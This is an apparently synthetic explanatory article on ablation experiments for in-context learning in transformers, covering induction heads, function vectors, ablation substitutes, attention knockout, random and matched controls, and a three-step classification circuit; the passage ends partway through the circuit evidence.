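# Ablation tests of in-context learning: one dominant mechanism or several parallel routes

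## Few-shot prompting, candidate mechanisms and what "dominant" can mean

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to carry out a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made it famous in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* with GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 175 billion parameters. The paper also set the standard terms for prompts. A few-shot prompt contains several worked examples, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a zero-shot prompt contains none. To study what happens inside a model when the examples help, researchers often disable part of the model, which they call ablation, and check whether it can still do the task.

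Here is a small sentiment prompt:

```
review: a warm and very funny film         sentiment: positive
review: two hours I will never get back    sentiment: negative
review: the cast deserved a better script  sentiment: negative
review: I would happily watch it again     sentiment:
```

Each of the top three lines is a demonstration. It consists of a text (the review), a label token ("positive" or "negative") and, just before the label, a forerunner token (here the colon after "sentiment"). A language model predicts each token from the position before it, so it predicts the label at the forerunner. The last line is the query, which has a review and a forerunner but no label. The model's answer is the label it gives the higher probability as the next token. The template comes from *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (Cho, Inoue and colleagues, 2024),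 which abbreviates a text to $x$, a forerunner to $s$ and a label to $y$, and marks the query's text and forerunner with a small $q$.

Without its top three lines, the prompt is zero-shot. A decent model may well still answer "positive", since its training text contained many film reviews. Few-shot accuracy by itself therefore overstates what the demonstrations do. Their effect is better measured by the demonstration gain, which is few-shot accuracy minus zero-shot accuracy. Cho and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, on six sentence-classification datasets. Its average accuracy was 68.55% with four demonstrations and 50.65% zero-shot, a gain of 17.90 points. Random guessing would give 32.50%, so the demonstrations supply about half of the model's 36-point lead over guessing. The gain can be much smaller. On the quiz dataset TriviaQA, GPT-3 got 64.3% zero-shot and 71.2%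 few-shot.

Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from its training. For sentiment tasks, the model must rely at least partly on recognition.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) uses "in-context learning" for something broader than few-shot learning: a model predicts tokens late in a text better than early ones. The paper measures this by comparing the prediction error at the 500th token with the error at the 50th. A model could do well on that measure and badly on few-shot tasks, or the reverse, so results about one do not automatically carry over to the other.

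### Why a transformer has many routes to one answer

A transformer, the architecture of all the models discussed here, splits its input into tokens and keeps one long vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. The stream starts as the token's embedding (a fixed vector for that word or word piece), and a stack of layers then adds to it. Each layer contains several attention heads and one multilayer perceptron, or MLP. An attention head moves information between positions. It reads the streams at earlier positions, weights them by their relevance to the current one, and adds the result to the current stream. An MLP works on each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

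The important word is "adds". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as simply the sum of the original embedding and the output of every earlier layer. For one position, after $L$ layers,

$$r_L = e + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(\sum_h a_{\ell,h} + m_\ell\Big),$$

where $e$ is the embedding, $a_{\ell,h}$ the output of head $h$ in layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ the output of that layer's MLP. The formula leaves out a rescaling step that models apply before each component reads the stream; the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the same simplification and labels it an approximation.

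Each component adds to the stream rather than replacing it, so information can skip components. What a head writes in layer 5 is still there in layer 30 unless something in between cancels it. Take a toy model with two layers of one head each, no MLPs, and fixed attention weights. It computes $(1+H_2)(1+H_1) = 1 + H_1 + H_2 + H_2H_1$, which gives four routes from input to output, through neither head, the first alone, the second alone, or both in turn. Thirty-two such layers would give over four billion routes. MLPs are not linear, so a real model does not break up into a sum like this, and most of the routes presumably carry nothing useful. But the architecture does not force an answer through a single route, and it would be a little surprising if training had produced only one.

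The model could answer the sentiment prompt by at least two routes. Attention heads could carry the content of "I would happily watch it again" to the final colon, where it directly makes "positive" a more likely output. Or the model could compare that content with the demonstrations and retrieve the label of a similar one.

### The candidate mechanisms

Induction is the route that fetches a token from earlier in the context. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, an induction head raises the logit of B. The usual shorthand is [A][B] … [A] → [B]. Olsson and colleagues define these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and it must make that token more likely as output (copying). It depends on a head in an earlier layer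 that copies information about each token into the next position, so that B's position contains information about A.

Literal matching is not much use in the sentiment prompt because no review repeats. Olsson and colleagues suggested that large models use a fuzzy version in which the new A only has to resemble the old one. Cho and colleagues propose a circuit (a set of components and connections that together carry out a behaviour) that works this way. In this circuit, the model forms a summary of each review at the colon after it, copies that summary to the label token, and at the query's colon retrieves the labels whose summaries resemble the query's.

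A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as "label the sentiment" or "give the antonym", that particular attention heads write into the residual stream. If an experimenter adds the vector to a run without demonstrations, the model can do the task. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, find these heads with a method from Todd and colleagues. They shuffle the labels among the demonstrations so that the prompt no longer teaches the task, then replace one head's output with its average output on correctly labelled prompts. The more this raises the model's score for the right answer, the more that head counts as a function vector head.

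Induction heads and function vectors differ most clearly on a task like country to capital. The correct capital appears in none of the demonstrations, so an induction head cannot copy it, whereas a function vector can specify the task and leave later layers to supply the city. On the sentiment prompt, both labels appear in the demonstrations and either mechanism could produce "positive", so we cannot distinguish them by measuring the intact model's accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt found little overlap between the top induction heads and the top function vector heads, but heads that score high on one measure tend to score fairly high on the other, so the two kinds are not cleanly separated.

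Finally, the answer can come from knowledge already in the weights, through the straight-to-output route that Cho and colleagues call direct decoding. This route would not help if the labels were "foo" and "bar", assigned arbitrarily, but with ordinary label words it is a serious candidate. Cho and colleagues also found that the model's internal summary of a text improves when demonstrations come before it, so some of the gain from demonstrations could come through this route without any label copying.

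### Three claims inside "dominant"

Cho and colleagues call their circuit "dominating" because disabling its steps seriously damages accuracy. Olsson and colleagues are more careful, and grade their evidence separately for the claim that induction heads contribute some of in-context learning and the claim that they contribute the majority. For large models, they rate the evidence for a majority as medium and correlational.

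"Dominant" can mean that a circuit is necessary: disable it, leave everything else alone, and the demonstration gain disappears. It can mean that the circuit is sufficient: disable everything else and the gain is still there. Or it can mean that the circuit carries the largest share of the gain. A natural way to put a number on the share is

$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{few-shot accuracy} - \text{accuracy after the cut}}{\text{demonstration gain}}.$$

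Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to experiments that overwrite a model's internal activations, stress that necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. A mechanism's share of the effect is a separate claim from both. When Cho and colleagues disabled the connections from the demonstrations' label tokens to the query's forerunner token in every layer of Llama 3 8B, accuracy fell by 10.22 points. That is 57% of the gain from demonstrations, so by this measure the connections account for most of it. They are not strictly necessary for a gain, because the model still scored almost 8 points above its zero-shot level. This ablation does not test sufficiency, which requires the opposite experiment.

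A toy example shows how much the three can differ. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the ways paths combine into three types of gate. An OR gate works if either input is present, an AND gate needs both, and an ADDER sums them. Suppose two routes, A and B, produce the whole gain from demonstrations in a model that scores 90% few-shot and 50% zero-shot (the numbers are invented).

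| How A and B combine | Cut A | Cut B | Cut both | Status of route A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 90% | 90% | 50% | sufficient, not necessary, share 0 |
| AND | 50% | 50% | 50% | necessary, not sufficient, share 100% |
| ADDER | 60% | 80% | 50% | largest share (75%), neither sufficient nor strictly necessary |

With only two routes, cutting B is the same as running A alone, so the "Cut B" column is also the sufficiency test for A. The shares sum to the total gain only in the ADDER row. Under OR, each route's share is zero, although the routes together produce the whole gain. Under AND, each route's share is 100%, which makes the total 200%.

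The OR row is the case most likely to mislead in ablation studies of in-context learning. An experimenter who cuts A and sees no change may wrongly conclude that A does nothing, and only cutting both routes would reveal the mistake. Automated circuit searches are prone to the same error. Most of them remove parts of the model and keep those whose removal changes its behaviour. Chen and colleagues show that this procedure fully recovers AND and ADDER gates but not OR gates. The resulting circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour while including only one of the two parallel routes.

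### What else can move the number after a cut

Suppose someone cuts the main circuit and accuracy stays higher than expected. The simplest explanation is a bypass route, a path active in the intact model that helps produce the same answer without passing through the circuit. Direct decoding is an example. Cutting the circuit doesn't affect such a path.

A backup does little in the intact model and becomes important only when another component is removed. The standard example comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on sentences like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Three attention heads write the correct name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that the model favors the right name over the wrong one by 2.57 logits, and that ablating all three heads changes this margin by only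 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. They also prove that measuring each component only in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component.

A counterweight opposes another component's signal in the intact model. Take the signal away and the opposition goes too, so the damage looks smaller than the component's real contribution, although nothing has switched on. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give this a formula. They write $\lambda$ for the strength of the main signal, with 1 for the intact model, 0 for signal removed and −1 for signal reversed, and find that many later components contribute

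$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what component $r$ contributes regardless of the main signal, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to that signal. The component is a counterweight if $\gamma_r$ is negative and a relay, which passes the signal on, if $\gamma_r$ is positive.

To illustrate the contrast with more invented numbers, suppose the main circuit adds 10 logits in favour of "positive" and one other component is present.

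| Other component | Its output, intact | Its output after the cut | Total, intact | Total after the cut | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass route | +4 | +4 | 14 | 4 | 10 |
| Backup | 0 | +4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Counterweight | −4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

With a bypass, the answer stays correct and the drop still measures the circuit's true contribution. With a backup, the answer also stays correct, but the drop understates that contribution. A counterweight hides just as much of the contribution, but the model is left with no preference. The size of the drop alone cannot distinguish a backup from a counterweight, and the two are hard to tell apart in practice. Ahmad and colleagues argue that apparent compensation is generally a counterweight reducing its opposition, and they include in this claim heads from the same GPT-2 circuit in which Gong and colleagues describe dormant backups.

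The remaining possibility is a shared part, which instead makes a circuit look more important than it is. A shared part is a component or connection that every route depends on. In the sentiment prompt, information about the query review has to reach the final colon whether the model then copies a label or decodes the answer directly. When Cho and colleagues cut the connections from the query text to its forerunner in all layers, accuracy fell by 28.38 points. Demonstrations add only 17.90 points, so the cut must also have destroyed ability that the model has without them. The formula gives a "share" of 159% here, a sign that it is measuring the wrong thing.

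Different tasks also often share components. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits of attention heads and MLPs for six tasks in models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Ablating a task's own circuit usually hurt performance on that task more than ablating a random set of equal size, which is the normal test of necessity. But it hurt performance hardly more than ablating a different task's circuit did. The average difference was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. In Llama 3.2 3B, the components common to the tasks were mostly MLPs, and the few shared attention heads had general-purpose roles.

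## How a component is disabled and what the drop is compared with

Ablating an attention head in a trained model always means replacing its output with another vector, because every later layer needs a vector of a fixed length at every position. The drop in accuracy therefore depends on the substitute as well as on the head. It also means little until the experimenter has measured the drop from disabling something comparable.

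### What to write in place of a head's output

At the final colon of the sentiment prompt, an attention head computes

$$h = W_O\sum_j A_j v_j .$$

Here $j$ runs over the tokens up to and including the colon, $v_j$ is the value vector the head computes from token $j$, and $A_j$ is the attention weight on that token. The weights sum to 1. The output projection $W_O$ turns the weighted sum of the values into a vector the size of the residual stream.

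Zero ablation replaces $h$ with a vector of zeros. The overview *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) credits the method to Michel and colleagues, who in 2019 removed the 144 heads of the language model BERT one at a time and found that most contributed little. Zero sounds like "no information", but Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral value for the model. A head may write much the same vector on every prompt, in which case the later layers learned to work with that vector present. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, makes this explicit by splitting a head's output on prompt $x$ into two parts,

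$$h(x) = \mu + \delta(x),$$

where $\mu$ is the head's average output over some reference set of prompts and $\delta(x)$ is whatever varies from prompt to prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation replaces $h(x)$ with $\mu$, so it removes only the variation.

Yin and Steinhardt use mean ablation for few-shot prompting because it keeps activations closer to normal, and they report that their findings hold under other methods too. The result can depend on which prompts are averaged. If the experimenter averages a head's output over sentiment prompts only, the average still contains the information that the task is to label sentiment, which is why such averages can be used to build function vectors. The ablated head therefore keeps supplying the task, and an important head looks unimportant. Averaging over many different tasks blurs the task information. The mean may also be a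 vector that never occurs in normal use. For example, if a head writes one thing for good reviews and another for bad ones, the average lies somewhere between the two.

Resample ablation avoids that problem by substituting the head's real output on another prompt, $h(x')$. But this output may contradict those of the other heads. For example, if the other heads carry the content of "I would happily watch it again" while this one carries the content of a negative review, the ablation has added misinformation as well as removing information. Counterfactual ablation chooses $x'$ to limit this conflict, for example by using the same prompt with the labels shuffled. That removes only what differs between the two prompts, which makes the result easier to interpret, but the experimenter has to design a suitable partner for every prompt.

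The choice of substitute may not matter much for very important heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads of Llama 3.1 8B that matter for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The score fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, against about 6% for five random heads. But in *Thinking Sparks!*, the versions of mean ablation that were practical to run often barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the study used zero ablation and treated a large drop only as evidence that the model needs those heads "under complete removal".

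Removing a head also changes what later heads attend to, and an experimenter can allow or prevent this. In their full ablation, Olsson and colleagues zeroed a head and let the rest of the model respond. In their pattern-preserving version, they recorded all attention patterns in the intact model, then zeroed the head and made the later heads use the recorded patterns. This second version misses any head that works by changing what other heads attend to. For example, induction heads depend on an earlier head to attend to the right token, but with the patterns frozen, they still attend to it after the earlier head is removed.

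### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a substitute can hurt the model. Deletion is the loss of the information that the component carried about this prompt. Spoofing is the damage from whatever the substitute puts in: the model treats the prompt as a different prompt, or receives a combination of signals that never came up in training. Only deletion measures the component's importance. Their proposal is to search for the constant that does the least harm,

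$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_a(x),\, M(x)\big)\big],$$

where $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M_a(x)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two are. The same constant goes in on every prompt, so it contains nothing about the particular prompt, and deletion is complete.

No substitute that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average than the best constant, meaning the one with the lowest average loss. Zero and the mean are both constants, so neither can give a lower loss. A resampled output is a constant drawn at random, and the average loss over those draws cannot be lower than the loss of the best constant. Any extra damage from these other methods must therefore come from spoofing.

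Li and Janson used each method to ablate every attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small on a task where the model has to pick the right name ("Mary and John went to the store"). For the median component, optimal ablation caused 11.1% of the damage caused by zero ablation, 17.7% of that caused by resampling and 33.0% of that caused by mean ablation. They interpret this to mean that nearly nine tenths of a typical zero-ablation result on this task is an artefact of setting the output to zero. The choice of method can also distort the ranking of components. Counterfactual ablation is probably the most trustworthy of the older methods when a good partner prompt exists. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking from optimal ablation, 0.825 with that from mean ablation and 0.590 with that from zero ablation.

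There is no formula for $a^*$, so the experimenter has to train it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the mean and runs up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent for each component, which is much more work than setting the component to zero. Some spoofing can also remain, since every possible value may carry some information.

In-context learning poses a further difficulty, which also affects the mean. If the experimenter trains $a^*$ only on sentiment prompts, it could become a function vector for sentiment, containing information about the task but not about any particular review. A function vector head would then appear dispensable because the constant supplies the same task information. Training the constant across many tasks should reduce this problem.

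### Cutting one attention connection

Cho and colleagues cut attention connections instead of whole heads. The standard way to do this is attention knockout, which Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, used to study how models retrieve facts. A head first computes a score $s_j$ for each token, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into weights:

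$$A_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}} .$$

Geva and colleagues set the score of an unwanted token to $-\infty$, which makes its weight exactly 0. The remaining weights still sum to 1, so they all grow. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) derives that masking before the softmax is equivalent to zeroing the weight afterwards and dividing the remaining weights by their sum. An experimenter can also zero the weight after the softmax without rescaling the others, so the total falls below 1.

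Take a head that puts 60% of its attention on the three labels of the sentiment prompt (the numbers are invented):

| Token that the final colon attends to | Intact | Weight zeroed after softmax | Score masked before softmax | Label weight spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "positive", first demonstration | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| "negative", second demonstration | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| "negative", third demonstration | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 |
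| The query's review | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Everything else | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Masking removes attention to the labels but also multiplies the weight on the query's review by 2.5. If the review by itself favours "positive", masking disables one route to the answer and strengthens another. Zeroing the labels' weights after the softmax avoids increasing the review's weight, but may make the head's output unusually small.

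More generally, let $m$ be the share of attention on the tokens that the experimenter cuts, $\bar v_{\text{cut}}$ the weighted average of their values, and $\bar v_{\text{rest}}$ the weighted average for all the other tokens. Before the output projection, the head's output changes by

$$\Delta_{\text{zeroed}} = -m\,\bar v_{\text{cut}}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{masked}} = m\,(\bar v_{\text{rest}} - \bar v_{\text{cut}}).$$

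Masking barely changes the output when the two averages are similar, however much attention it removes, but it changes the output more than zeroing does when they point in opposite directions. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) also concludes that rescaling the remaining weights can shrink or enlarge the error.

The size of the change in a layer's output also does not predict the size of the change in the model's final output. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) cut attention to the first token in models that control robots. On average, masking disturbed the attention layer's output more than zeroing the token's value did, but it disturbed the robot's final action less from all 15 starting states.

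Cho and colleagues write only that they zeroed the connections, which suggests a cut after the softmax but leaves unclear whether they rescaled the other weights. They report that most heads put little attention on the labels, so for those heads $m$ is small and rescaling would change little. It could matter for the few heads that attend strongly to the labels, which are the focus of the experiment.

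The last column of the table shows a milder intervention, which keeps the total attention on the labels but removes the preference among them. Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, did something similar in models that match points or shapes across two images, redistributing the attention that 16 to 32 heads sent from the second image to the first while keeping its total fixed. Accuracy fell by 15 to 32 points on tasks with copied shapes or two views of the same scene, compared with at most 7 points for control heads. Zhang also recalculated the drop using only items on which the length of the residual stream vector stayed in its usual range. This simple check for abnormal activations could also be used in few-shot studies. On the sentiment prompt, though, an even spread would make the head promote the wrong answer, because two of the three labels are "negative".

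Blocking attention between two positions in one layer does not stop the same information from passing between them in another. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked it in several neighbouring layers at once, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Even if attention from the final colon to a label is blocked in every layer, information from the label can still reach the colon through a word in the query's review.

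### Hook placement, floors and ceilings: Huang's audit

*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) tests how far choices like these can change a result in GPT-2 small. In the main task, copying, the model reads four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and should continue with the fourth. The comparison task is adding two numbers between 1 and 20. Huang generated 200 examples of each task, and used half of the copying examples to choose heads and the other half to test them.

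The first problem was in the code. Each of the twelve heads in a layer of GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers, $z_1$ to $z_{12}$, and the output projection mixes all 768 of them:

$$\text{layer output} = W_O\,[z_1; z_2; \dots; z_{12}] .$$

To remove the third head, the experimenter has to zero $z_3$ before this multiplication. An experimenter can easily attach the intervention (the hook) to the output of the whole attention block instead, and zero the third group of 64 numbers there. But each of those numbers already contains contributions from all twelve heads, so this removes part of every head's contribution instead of all of the third head's. Huang found this mistake in existing, unaudited code. Across the model's 144 heads, the effects from the wrong method had a correlation of 0.057 with the effects from the correct one, and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in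 common. Nothing would have alerted the experimenter, since the code runs and still ranks some heads above others. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) states that it substitutes its means immediately before the output projection, which is the correct place, and it would help if every ablation study were as explicit.

The second problem was that accuracy was a poor measure of the drop. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right. A very damaging ablation would lower that score, but removing a head could greatly reduce the model's confidence without changing which word it ranks first. The addition score is more misleading. It was 0.0%, which no ablation can lower, so any head whose removal hurts copying would seem specific to copying. Huang therefore used the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. The average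 was −0.83 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for copying, equivalent to a probability of about 44%, and −7.44 nats for addition, or about 0.06%, so an ablation could raise or lower either one.

Few-shot accuracy can also hide the effect of an ablation when zero-shot accuracy is already high. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, and got 92.4% zero-shot and 94.6% with ten demonstrations. An ablation could remove the entire 2.2-point gain from the demonstrations, and the drop would look like noise.

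Huang used log-probability and the correct hook to pick the five heads that mattered most on the first half of the copying data. On the other half, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. The average drop was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind reached 0.412, so p = 0.001 in both comparisons. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly identical on the two halves (rank correlation 0.974). Huang removed the heads one at a time, so these averages don't measure the effect of removing all five together.

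The results did not support the claim that these heads matter specifically for copying. For each head, Huang subtracted the harm that disabling it did to addition from the harm it did to copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the five heads and 0.011 for random heads (p = 0.078). Huang then ran the experiment once more with 500 examples per task, having committed in advance to report the outcome. The difference for the five heads fell to 0.056 nats, and p rose to 0.274.

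On DistilGPT2, a smaller related model with six layers, the wrong hook again produced useless rankings (r = 0.001), and the chosen heads again exceeded both controls. This time, however, the task-specific advantage was large, at 0.492 nats against 0.023 (p = 0.001). The two models are closely related yet disagree, so it is hard to generalise from them. Addition is also a strange comparison task for a model that cannot add, since it is unclear what ability a falling log-probability would reflect. Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the 0.412 nats may be due to spoofing, a limitation the paper acknowledges in different words.

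### Choosing what else to disable

Removing any handful of heads does some damage, so the minimum control is to remove the same number at random. Accuracy can fall less when induction heads are removed than when random heads are. In the same experiments on Llama 3 8B, zeroing the top 1% of induction heads lowered zero-shot accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, by 1.6 points, while zeroing a random 1% of heads lowered it by 5.1. On the hate-speech dataset ETHOS with five demonstrations, the drops were 1.3 points for the top 3% of induction heads and 7.2 for a random 3% of heads.

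One random set is not enough. The random heads in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization* cost 6% on GSM8K with a standard deviation of almost the same size, so a single draw could suggest anything from no damage to a serious loss. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, who studied heads that attend to images, rank the chosen set among many random ones. If $b$ of $R$ random sets do at least as well as the chosen set, then

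$$p = \frac{b+1}{R+1}.$$

With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05, and a correction for testing several hypotheses would raise it above that threshold. They used 250 sets for their main claims. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning* used 16 random sets for one of its measures and three for another.

The drop also depends on which layers the ablated heads are in. Heads in the first layers feed everything after them, so if the chosen heads are there, ablating them can cause a larger drop than ablating a random set from the whole model, simply because of their position. A layer-matched control draws the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen set contains, excluding the chosen heads.

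Held-out data guards against a different error, which is mistaking luck for a real effect. When researchers pick the five heads with the largest effects out of 144, some will rank that high partly by luck, and measuring them again on the same examples will overstate their effects. Huang held out examples, while Yin and Steinhardt held out whole tasks, using 26 to find function vector heads and 19 others to test the ablations. Holding out tasks is the better test of a claim about in-context learning in general, because a head could be reliably important on new examples of one task and irrelevant to every other task.

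An off-target task shows whether the damage is general. Kadir and Sonntag also built sets of heads meant to cause general damage, including whole layers and random sets of 200 or 400 heads. These scored at most 0.025 on a measure of how much the model relies on the heads to identify what is in an image, while the sets under study scored about 0.125. In few-shot prompting, the natural off-target task is the same task without demonstrations. Zeroing the top 1% of induction heads in Llama 3 8B lowered ten-shot accuracy on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, by 5.2 points. Zero-shot accuracy also fell by 3.6 points, so most of the ten-shot drop appears not to be specific to in-context learning.

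### Random connections and a control matched for attention

For each of their cuts, Cho and colleagues also removed an equal number of random attention connections from the same layers. Cutting the connections from the labels to the final colon caused a drop of 10.22 points, while the random cut caused a drop of 0.06. This rules out little beyond the possibility that any cut of that size would hurt the model.

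A prompt of 100 tokens has 5,050 possible connections in each head, counting those from a token to itself, and only 100 of them end at the final position, where the model gives its answer. If the experimenter removes four at random, there is about a 92% chance that none of them ends there. Most connections also carry very little attention, because the weights arriving at a position sum to 1 however many tokens precede it, and Cho and colleagues observed that many heads concentrate on separators such as colons and line breaks. Random cuts therefore mostly delete connections that contribute very little. It would be more interesting to compare label connections with others that carry a lot of attention.

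*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) has the same problem with directions in the residual stream. Removing random directions had 0.7% of the effect of removing the chosen ones, but a few random directions in a stream of 5,120 dimensions capture only a tiny part of what the model writes there. The paper acknowledges that this control cannot show whether the effect is specific to the chosen directions or would come from removing any directions the model uses, and that it did not run a control that could.

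The corresponding control for label connections would instead cut the final colon's connections to other tokens, such as words in the demonstrations' reviews. For each head in each layer, these tokens would be chosen to receive about as much total attention from the colon as the label tokens do. The control would use the same cutting method and the same treatment of the remaining weights, and it would be repeated with many different choices of tokens. If the drop is again close to zero, the labels matter for what they contain. If it is close to 10 points, the original result mostly showed that the model performs worse when it loses a lot of its input at the final position.

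In some heads, the only token with enough attention for a match may be the first one in the prompt, which often receives heavy attention but contributes little content. Matching on the length of the vector that the cut connections add to the residual stream would be safer than matching on attention weight alone. This length is $\lVert W_O \sum_j A_j v_j \rVert$, where $j$ runs over the cut tokens.

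*Label Words are Anchors* (2023) used a partly matched control. It stopped label words from attending to the demonstration text before them and, for comparison, did the same to random non-label words. Blocking label words in the first five layers had a far larger effect than blocking random words, but blocking label words in the last five layers made almost no difference.

The result of Cho and colleagues might well hold with a matched control. Kadir and Sonntag repeated their comparison with random heads matched for both layer and attention to the image, and still found every effect. But the near-zero drops from random ablations in the few-shot experiments do not show that the result of Cho and colleagues would hold with such a control.

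### What a single drop establishes

Huang ranks causal claims about a component in five levels, from weakest to strongest: the component correlates with the behaviour, the relevant information can be decoded from it, intervening on it has an effect, that effect is specific to the task, and the component plays a role in the mechanism. A drop that exceeds matched controls on held-out data supports a claim at the third level, an effect of intervening. The GPT-2 small result supports no stronger claim because it failed the specificity test.

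Disabling a head can badly hurt copying even if that head isn't an induction head. Copying a repeated sequence is the textbook case of induction, yet three of the five heads whose loss does the most damage are in the model's first layer. They cannot be induction heads, because an induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. They may do some basic processing of words that copying needs, as do many other tasks.

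The drop in accuracy can overstate a component's share of the demonstration gain, because the cut may also cause general damage to the model. On RTE, dividing the 5.2-point loss by the 8.3-point demonstration gain gives a share of 63%. But the gain measured again in the damaged model was 6.7 points, only 19% smaller. Measuring zero-shot accuracy after the cut as well as before it corrects for this general damage, but not for other components that change their output once the first is gone, or for a second route that only a joint cut would expose.

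## A three-step circuit and the damage from cutting each step

The cut from the label tokens to the final colon belongs to a larger experiment. Cho and colleagues, in *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*, break few-shot classification into three steps, assign a set of attention connections to each step, and measure how far accuracy falls without them. On the sentiment prompt, the steps work like this:

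1. Encoding. The colon after each review collects a summary of that review ($x_i \to s_i$). The query's colon does the same for the query's review ($x_q \to s_q$).
2. Merging. Each label token copies the summary from the colon before it ($s_i \to y_i$). The stream at the second label then contains both the word "negative" and a summary of "two hours I will never get back".
3. Retrieval and copying. The query's colon attends to the labels whose summaries resemble its own, and copies those labels into its own stream ($y_i \to s_q$), where they raise the score of the matching answer.

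Merging and retrieval together are a form of fuzzy induction, with the summary as token A and the label as token B.

### Evidence that the steps take place

Cho and colleagues looked for the steps mainly in Llama 3 70B because its 80 layers make it easier to see one step follow another. In Llama 3 8B, Falcon 7B and Falcon 40B, the steps occur in overlapping layers.

If encoding happens, the colon should contain a usable summary of the text before it. The team compared Llama's state at the colon with vectors from BGE M3, a separate model that represents the meaning of sentences. The two models use different coordinates, so comparing the vectors directly would be meaningless, but one can compare which texts each model treats as similar. For each of 512 texts, take the 64 nearest other texts according to each model and count the overlap:

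$$\text{alignment}_i = \frac{\big|N^{\text{Llama}}_{64}(i)\cap N^{\text{BGE}}_{64}(i)\big|}{64}$$

Unrelated representations would score about 64/512, or 0.125. Alignment at the colon rises over roughly the first 28 layers and then stays high. Alignment is also higher at the colon than at the last word of the text or at the label token.

The second test uses a centroid classifier, which averages the model's state at the colon over the training texts for each label, then assigns a new text to the label with the nearest average. At layer 34 the classifier is 84.27% accurate, compared with 66.19% for the full model. The comparison is a little unfair because the classifier was trained on 256 labelled texts, while the model was given four. Layer 34 also comes just after layer 31, which has the most heads attending to the correct labels, so the state may already include retrieved labels as well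 as the summary of the text.

Accuracy doesn't depend on the colon in particular. On SST-2, it is 91.60% with the normal template and 91.41% with "@" in place of the colons. Removing the colons, the line breaks and the words "sentence" and "sentiment" all at once lowers it to 50.98%, about the same as guessing.

To test merging, the team replaced the real labels with "A", "B" and "C", because a word like "positive" already groups the texts by class and would inflate the alignment score at the label token before any copying. With the neutral letters, the alignment between the colon in one layer and the label token in the next jumps once the colon's summary has stopped improving. In the same layers, many heads attend strongly from the label to the colon. The threshold for "strongly" was five times an even share of attention, or 5% in a prompt of 100 tokens. The number of such heads is almost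 the same when the label is wrong, which suggests that they copy the summary whether or not the label is correct. Tokens elsewhere in the prompt copy from the token before them to much the same degree, so this copying isn't specific to labels.

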